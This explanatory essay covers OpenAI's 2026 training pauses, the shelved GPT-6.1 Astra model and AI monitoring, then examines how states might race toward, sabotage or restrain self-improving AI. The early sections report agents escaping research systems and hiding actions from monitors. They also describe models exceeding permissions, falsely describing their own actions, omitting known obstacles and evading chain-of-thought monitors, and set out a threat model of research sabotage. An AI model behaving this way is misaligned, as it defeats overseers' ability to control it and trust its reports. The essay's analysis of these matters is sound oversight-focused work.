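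According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, along with internal inference. The company announced this three weeks later, on 23 October.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had found. It reported finding no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors noticing. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

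Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days was enough. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* in The Straits Times (2026).

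On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had exceeded its permissions without asking more often than its predecessor, and it had sometimes given a false account of its own actions. It was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

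Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem to the Wall Street Journal as a trade-off. She said a model has to stay within its instructions but also avoid "laziness" and keep working when it meets an obstacle. The same trade-off applies when a supervisor delegates research to an agent. If the agent stops to ask about every difficulty, it saves the supervisor little time, but if it works around every obstacle, it may bypass a safeguard. Competition to build more useful agents pushes developers to make them more persistent, so commercial pressure can reduce safety even if nobody decides to remove a safety check.

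The cancellation came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. Over the following weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and scored higher on a broad index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

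OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release but kept its base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned more reinforcement learning to correct the deceptive behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol still went on sale. The cancelled model's successor arrived on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after Astra's planned release, depending on the intended day in October.

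A high bar for release also does little to reduce a danger that arises inside the company. Many of OpenAI's known incidents involved models it never intended to sell, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Jain said the company wants development to be safe wherever it happens, but that the bar is "extremely high" when a model goes to users. A model that helps build its successor does so before it reaches users, and it may never be released to them.

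### GPT-6.2 Astra and the self-improvement threshold

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for self-improvement, which the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not meet. Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

OpenAI used five tests for self-improvement, which Mowshowitz quotes from the model's system card, the safety report published with it:

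| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Work out from code and logs why a real OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at one task, with limited time and computing power |
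| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and make predictions about new examples |

The first two are "initial stage" evaluations and the others are "secondary stage". Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a "huge jump" and sees it as a sign of how fast AI can go from slightly helpful at a task to very helpful. He thinks the tests don't give a great picture on their own but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

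In all five tests the model works on a well-defined problem, and in four of them it has to improve a number. None requires it to decide what is worth studying or to notice that a line of research is going nowhere, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at this kind of judgment. The tests are a reasonable match for the High threshold, because that describes an engineering assistant. They would be a poor way to find out whether a model had reached Critical, because a model could get top marks in all five and still be unable to run a research programme.

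At the High level, the policy allows release if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misbehaving models and strengthened the containment of internal training and testing. It also limited who can use versions of the model with looser restrictions. Its threat model, the part of the system card that sets out what could go wrong, starts with a model that damages research that later decisions rely on. The damaged research might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it passed both automated checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures for future models.

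The system card also contains some unwelcome results. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Those monitors are among the main protections against the damage to research described in OpenAI's threat model. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting all this openly and calls the safeguards "not nothing", but he doesn't expect they would be enough when it mattered most.

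OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave misleading accounts of its work, but seven weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which left out known problems more often than GPT-6 Astra had. The two decisions could still be consistent. Omitting an obstacle may be much less serious than lying about an action, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far better than GPT-6.1 Astra at staying within its permissions. But the public record would look much the same if OpenAI had changed its standard between September and November.

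OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release something in November, whatever its safety tests found. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at its launch, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 60 but behind Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored about 57. OpenAI also cut Astra's main prices by 20%, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* repeatedly compares the new model's scores and costs with those of Fable 5.2.

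The day after the launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes its new procedures. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also requires safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that this slows its releases.

### How much automated research stopped

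Research agents run on existing models, so a company can pause the reinforcement learning that makes its next model and still have agents work on code, data and experiments for when training resumes. OpenAI partly did this during its summer pause. In mid-August, while its largest training run was on hold, its agents were still putting in more workdays than its researchers, and use of the agents seems to have kept growing through the autumn.

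The pauses interrupted some research by agents. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Most useful research agents need to execute code. OpenAI later provided a more limited and secure way to run code and let jobs resume one by one, giving priority to safety and alignment work. The September pause went further by covering internal inference of the frontier models, but it lasted only 11 days.

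Together, the two main pauses took up 25 days, about half of the seven weeks for which the median model held the lead. If OpenAI's software was otherwise on track to become three times as efficient over a year, losing 25 days of progress would leave it about 7% less efficient than without the pauses. The actual loss could be smaller, since much of the work continued, or larger, since some runs waited longer and OpenAI reported "significant costs and delays" from its security upgrades alone.

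The repairs have also given AI more of the work of supervising AI. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's activity as it runs and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. People get involved when the system reports a likely serious violation, and they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. Other models also had a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for OpenAI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

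Using AI systems to watch thousands of agents may well be the safest approach, since people could never read everything the agents do. A company indifferent to safety would also not pay a 20% surcharge for it. But this approach meant that caution and automation grew together in 2026. OpenAI kept its agents and added other AI systems to watch them, and it does not seem to have handed the research back to people.

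### Meta's objection

In September Altman and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI had also written that alignment and monitoring were not good enough for the industry to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to an ETV Bharat report from that month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

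On this view, each developer can hold back a model that isn't ready without anyone else needing to stop. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view fairly well. OpenAI acted alone, a rival launched a model the same day, and OpenAI released a successor within two months. Companies that have just had an embarrassing failure may be the first to want everyone else to slow down, so their calls for a slowdown deserve a little suspicion.

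The argument is strongest for faults that would hurt a developer's own customers, because a developer loses business by selling an agent that lies or exceeds its permissions. It is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people, or when a developer can profit from using a model internally without selling it. Meta's delay is evidence that a company will protect itself and its users, but it doesn't show whether Meta would give up faster research to protect everyone else.

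### Did competition override caution?

One reading of the year is that competition outweighed the reasons to slow down. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge because of competitors. OpenAI released its first Critical model within a month of suspecting that the model was Critical, restarted training after 11 days, and released a High model with known weaknesses when rivals had overtaken it. After each pause, the company did more automated research than before.

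The other reading is that the companies acted cautiously even when it put them at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI stopped valuable training twice, kept its largest run on hold until it had raised its security requirements, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished flagship model, just before a conference for its prospective customers. For several weeks afterwards, it sold a model that had fallen behind its rivals. If competition always overrode caution, OpenAI would have started selling Astra in October with a warning in its system card.

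Other motives could have produced the same behaviour. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due the week OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A day after the cancellation, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A company about to sell shares has reason to show fast progress, but also to avoid another scandal caused by its newest product.

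These pressures make the pauses weaker evidence of good intentions, but no weaker as evidence that companies can slow down. If lawsuits and bad publicity lead a developer to stop dangerous training, they counteract competition, whatever the developer's executives believe. But these pressures may work only after something has visibly gone wrong. The damage to research that OpenAI's threat model describes would be invisible at first, so it wouldn't initially prompt lawsuits or bad publicity.

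The second reading better fits OpenAI's decisions about specific faults, and the first better fits the companies' policies and their use of research agents. Each time a company stopped, it had a definite failure to fix and could expect to finish within weeks. Nobody has yet had to choose between caution and a lead when the danger was uncertain and the fix might take a year. A developer would face that choice at the Critical level for self-improvement, where OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt until it knows what safeguards would be enough.

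Some kinds of conduct would be strong evidence against the view that competition always overrides reasons to slow down. One would be a developer keeping a model out of its own research for several months while rivals pulled ahead, with no recent scandal or lawsuit to explain the decision. Another would be Anthropic pausing over missing safeguards when it was plainly not in the lead, since its new policy does not require a pause in that case. A third would be a company letting outside evaluators decide when a pause ends, and waiting for them even if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

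The view that developers will stay cautious would be seriously weakened if OpenAI released a model that did as badly as GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests, or raised the Critical threshold for self-improvement just as a model reached it. It would also fail if a rival's launch led a developer to end a pause before finishing the repairs. OpenAI could settle part of the question now by publishing the results of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same honesty and permission tests, along with the score each needed for release.

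## Judging what a state would do about a rival's self-improving AI

A company that falls behind loses customers, but a government may fear that the first state to have AI build its own successors will be able to dominate all the others. The government could try to do this first, threaten to sabotage any rival that tries, or hold back and try to persuade the rival to do the same. To choose, it has to judge how much advantage a small lead would give.

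### What a four-month lead could turn into

Suppose state A is 4 months ahead of state B when A fully automates its AI research, which makes the research five times as fast. Over the next 4 months, A makes 20 months of ordinary progress while B makes 4. B has then reached the point where A automated, but A's lead has grown from 4 months of ordinary progress to 20.

If B then automates too and also moves five times as fast, it needs only another four months to reach where A is now. A's lead in calendar time is the same as at the start, but A's AI is much further ahead of B's at any given moment. If automated research keeps accelerating, that gap in capability grows, though B still follows the same path four months behind. The lead is therefore decisive only if A can use its better AI within those four months to stop B or make B's weapons useless.

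The lead also shrinks quickly under other assumptions. The table changes one thing at a time in the same invented example.

| Change to the example | Months until B automates | A's lead at that point, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 |
| A shortage of chips limits the speed-up to twofold | 4 | 8 |
| B's existing agents already double its pace | 2 | 10 |
| A quarter of A's new progress reaches B at once, through publications and departing staff | 1.8 | 9 |
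| B steals A's latest model after one month | 1 | 0 |

The theft case assumes that B has enough chips to run the stolen model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that a capable state might steal a model's weights despite strict security, and points out that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The fivefold speed-up is also far larger than a sustained doubling, which Anthropic had not yet reached in July 2026.

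A lead in AI also has to turn into military power. Katzke and Futerman say the jump in capability would have to be very fast for this to happen, because rivals could match a gradual one or intervene before it was complete. They say the jump would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening to retaliate.

Rendall and colleagues report fears that superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people at nearly everything, could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. They also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even methods devised by a superintelligence. New weapons also have to be procured and produced, and four months is very little time for that. A cyberattack would take much less time, and if it stopped B's research, A would have longer to do everything else.

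### Racing to be first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, a state could not tolerate coming second, and the winner's promise to behave well would be worth little because nobody could enforce it. Dario Amodei, who now wants a slower pace, wrote in October 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

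Racing is a state's best choice only if winning would give it a decisive advantage, its rival is likely to build superintelligence if left alone, the state can control what it builds, and the rival will let it finish.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could take extinction seriously and still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control and causing a disaster that threatens humanity. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice, with a 10% risk instead of 20%.

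The comparison leaves out the risk of war. If there is also a 15% chance that China attacks to stop the project, and Washington considers an attack equally disastrous, the total risk of building rises to 23.5% and holding back is safer. The 20% could also change, because an American project could push China into building its own, and an agreement could make that less likely.

Aschenbrenner also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a state with a "healthy lead" could spend part of it on extra alignment work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In the example above, however, A's 20-month lead would let it stop for only four months before B caught up. Four months might be enough if AI did alignment research as fast as it did everything else and people could tell whether the results were sound. But agents have so far done best at research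 that a computer can score, and nobody has a reliable way to score whether a superintelligence is safe.

Rendall and colleagues also find the later steps of this plan unclear. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care about safety after winning. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States as well as keep out a foreign one.

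### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Like Aschenbrenner, they assume that sole control of superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest. Rivals would know this and watch one another's projects, and none could rely on another's assurances of peaceful use. A state that saw a rival getting close would therefore try to disable its project, perhaps first by covertly degrading its training runs, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by destroying its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to gain sole control.

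The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it can therefore deter even when nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They think the threat is realistic because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

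States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. It also says that stability depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. These precedents are only a partial guide, because Iran and Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

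One objection is that sabotage might be too weak a penalty to deter anyone. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis applied the usual conditions for deterrence to the proposal and found that it did not meet them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. A government that thought it had a 10% chance of getting past the saboteurs might therefore try.

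Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against such a government. The government would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable argument for sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but it means accepting that a determined rival may not be deterred.

### Knowing when a rival has crossed the line

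Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang single out fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call an "intelligence recursion", as worth deterring. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. To deter it, a state has to know when a rival has started.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why a rival's AI progress is hard to monitor. Spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its R1 model, which had needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Research is also spread across many companies and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence agency could confirm it.

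Automated research is especially hard to detect from outside because it needs no new buildings. A data center can use the same chips and power whether a researcher studies an agent's code or approves it unread. Even AI developers' suppliers know little about it. Sarma and colleagues found that frontier developers don't systematically tell the leading hardware vendors how much of their research is automated or how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments.

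A state could fail to notice that a rival's AI is building its own successor, or it could attack a harmless project. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given month that a rival has begun letting its AI do this, and that an intelligence agency would raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. Only about 16% of its alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on all of them would usually be acting against a harmless project, even though the agency would look accurate in tests.

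Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it fears that the other will attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near. Spying might calm these fears, but a spy who can inspect a rival's model may also be able to steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They want states to agree on ways to verify what their rivals are doing. They are right that hidden projects would be dangerous anyway, but poor visibility does more damage to a strategy that relies on governments acting on what they see.

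The line may also be too vague. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous research is a specific activity, and that some ambiguity can help. For example, American generals have suggested they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals have avoided testing how destructive it would have to be.

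Ambiguity works less well here because a project can advance a long way before it crosses the stated line. In the earlier example of the bottleneck formula, a state with AI doing 95% of the research could already be moving more than 14 times as fast. A rival that attacked then would be striking a project that had not crossed the line, but if it waited for full autonomy, it might be too late. Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years according to most projections, which would leave time to respond. They also say that states could agree on earlier lines if they could verify them.

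### Where sabotage could lead

A state that loses a training run to a cyberattack might retaliate against the attacker's data centres, and covert sabotage could become a military conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja want to limit this danger with an agreed ladder of responses, so that governments understand small acts of sabotage as warnings, and with continuing talks about which projects are unacceptable. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, but the state under attack would probably disagree, particularly if it believed its project was safe or commercial.

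Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence has one advantage over racing, in that it slows both sides down. But they expect AI to improve computer security. If a rival's project became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, a government could threaten it only with missiles. Under MAIM, the government would then have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it.

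To avoid this, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects so much that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This advice is hard to follow because the same defences stop thieves. A developer whose systems a foreign government can sabotage has probably also left its weights open to theft, and a stolen model can spread self-improving AI to a less careful state. Companies also need strong containment to keep their own agents from escaping, as OpenAI found in 2026.

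It is uncertain whether a government would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion, and they compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war. A crisis could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

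### Holding back

Katzke and Futerman use the racing argument's own assumptions to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals would have good reason to attack a project before it finished. They argue that the United States could escape this danger in three ways, none of which helps much. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely at that scale. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

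In one cited war game, the states that came second regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players risk much less than a real government does, so the game shows that the idea of military conflict occurs to them but is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

If AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because the AI would have to improve extremely fast to gain that advantage before anyone could copy it, perhaps by taking over its own development, leaving people very little time to find ways to control it. Even a perfectly controlled AI would give a small group in one company or government overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

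Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through what they call a triple risk: a state that races could lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of its AI. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races. The third would affect every country, including those that did not race.

If both states saw matters this way, each would prefer mutual restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

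$$10p > 2p + (1-p),$$

which is true when $p$ is above one-ninth. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure its rival will too. Above 10, the state does better by racing whatever the rival does. The payoff should be low if a lone racer is likely to face war or lose control of its AI. A leader who trusts the engineers to keep control will estimate a much higher payoff, and Katzke and Futerman can't prove that leader wrong, since they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

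Katzke and Futerman were also optimistic in 2024 that a superintelligence project would be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. So far, companies that sell chatbots and coding tools have begun to automate AI research with the same models they sell. A ban would therefore be harder to define and more expensive than Katzke and Futerman expected, though the largest training runs still need data centres that are hard to hide.

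*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Agreement among these papers is weaker support than it may seem, because Leonard Dung is an author of this one as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the triple risk.

### When precautions look like a bid for dominance

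Even states that all want to hold back may end up racing because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. A state does something to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and responds, and the first state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

Automated AI research makes it hard to tell a rival's precautions from an attempt to gain an advantage. A government may guard its data centres more closely only to stop theft, but the guards also protect against sabotage, and a state preparing to pull ahead of its rivals would want that protection too. A state that keeps a dangerous model secret can look as if it is hiding a breakthrough. A state that keeps a lead as a safety margin has the same military options as one that intends conquest.

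A state's safety research can alarm its rivals. Suppose a state puts 10,000 AI research agents to work on alignment. They would use the same models, chips and software as agents building a more capable successor. Because the state could switch them to that work in an afternoon, a rival would have to judge the project by what it could do the following week.

Public statements make this worse. Katzke and Futerman note that American advocates who call for military superiority through AI give China and Russia a clear reason to fear an American project. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. But China may start if it believes that the United States already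 has. The lack of public evidence is also weak reassurance, because a government would want to hide such a project.

A state can reduce the suspicion by doing things that would make little sense if it wanted to dominate. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment problems, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make research agents more reliable also make them more useful for building the next model, while permissive action links don't make a bomb more powerful. Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour would be safer to share than techniques for training better agents.

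### Which beliefs lead to which choice

A government's choice depends mainly on how fast it thinks automated research will go, whether it thinks anyone can control the result, and what it expects its rival to do.

| What the government believes | What it would probably choose |
|---|---|
| Automation gives a modest speed-up, or rivals catch up before a lead can be used | Ordinary competition, with cooperation on safety |
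| The first state will dominate and can control its AI, and the rival will try to build it but can't stop others | Race |
| The first state will dominate, and the rival will try but has a project that outsiders can see and reach | Threaten sabotage |
| Winning would probably bring war or loss of control, and the rival would stop too if it felt safe | Hold back |

Some of these beliefs are hard to combine. A government that expects a decisive advantage has to think progress will be very fast, which leaves less time to test whether the AI is under control. Racing makes sense only if the government is confident it can control the AI despite the shorter testing time, and also expects a nuclear-armed rival to do nothing. Racing is therefore the hardest choice to justify, unless the government is nearly certain that the rival will build superintelligence anyway.

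Sabotage is most plausible when progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for it to notice and respond. If superintelligence follows automation within weeks, a warning comes too late, and if it takes a decade, few governments will risk a conflict to stop it. A government could hold back at any speed of progress, but it would need some confidence about its rival. At present it would have to get that from intelligence reports and public statements, since it can't observe how much research its rival's AI does.

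The least worried state may decide for the rest, as with the two developers who disagreed about the danger. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". It gets worse as more states become able to build such an AI, because at least one of them is then more likely to badly underestimate the danger.

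## Checking what governments have done so far

A government's spending and rules are better evidence of what it has chosen than its speeches. A government can push automated AI research with money, contracts or orders, permit it by leaving companies alone, or restrain it with an enforceable rule. In November 2026 the leaders of China and Britain both said that people must always control AI, but neither had taken any public step that would stop a developer from handing more of its research to AI agents.

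### The United States

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the Biden White House had also flagged automated AI research as a key concern in a national security memorandum.

Companies then told the new administration what they wanted from its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and for pressure on foreign governments whose rules might hold back American companies. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips and a government able to test powerful models quickly. The administration published the plan in July 2025 and gave both companies some of what they wanted. The plan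 promised fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, stricter enforcement of chip controls and national security tests of frontier models. It makes the chips and electricity for automating AI research easier to get, though it doesn't tell anyone to automate that research.

Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission comes closer to a push. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The government is using its own computers to automate research, but mostly in fields other than AI. Some of the results would still help AI research, since better chips help AI developers directly and an agent that learns to plan good experiments in one science may plan better ones in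 another.

The military is also buying more AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that in September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' AI and drone capabilities. This money is for using AI in war and isn't evidence of funding for AI that builds better AI, though classified budgets could contain some.

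On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI's September pause began before the company signed, so the accord did not cause it.

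An auditor could still help by examining how a company uses its agents and publishing the findings. If the auditor reports only to the board, the public will learn nothing new. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton would need the power to inspect a developer's work or stop it in order to restrain the developer, and a voluntary accord can't give him that power.

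Trump has refused to make binding rules for American developers. He declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, however, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulations, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

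The American rules that have real force apply to China's AI research. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese organisations had been renting access to chips in overseas data centres because they were not allowed to buy them. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the best processor Chinese customers can get with an export licence.

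Some people defend these controls as a way to make AI development safer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time to manage the risks of automated AI research. They also want the government and the public to see more of that research. If the research passed a threshold of severe risk, companies would have reason to move resources from the most dangerous projects to safer ones. They aren't certain that slowing down would be worthwhile, and they recommend only steps that would make sense even if the danger never arose. So far, the administration has done much more to extend the lead than to prepare to use it. Without that preparation, American companies can use the extra time to develop AI faster.

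### China

China's government also spends heavily on AI. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and calls for using AI to speed up scientific discovery. Like the Genesis Mission, the plan promotes automated research in general but does not tell companies to have AI systems build their own successors.

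Officials have been warier about AI that escapes control. In September 2024 a national standards committee warned in its non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework* that future AI might replicate itself and try to seize control from people. At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

China's binding rules apply at a later stage. Companies must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, but the 2023 regulation exempts models that a company develops and uses only internally. The regulation therefore doesn't require a Chinese developer to register an unreleased model that it uses to build the next one.

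Leading Chinese companies talk openly about AI that improves itself. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described a path to superintelligence whose last stage is "self-iteration". In March 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax claimed that its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development and could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow in the company's reinforcement learning research, a figure that isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%. Both Chinese companies were promoting their products when they made these statements.

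At least some Chinese companies say they want to reach superintelligence, which complicates the view, which Rendall and colleagues found persuasive, that China isn't racing towards it. It is harder to establish whether the state has told them to. Beijing can pressure companies in private, so the lack of a published order is weaker evidence against state direction in China than it would be in the United States.

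### Britain's line in the sand

The British government relies mainly on AISI, which it set up in November 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham published on 30 November 2026, AISI wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's main conclusions. AISI believes that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though AISI is "highly uncertain" about this. It also found that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

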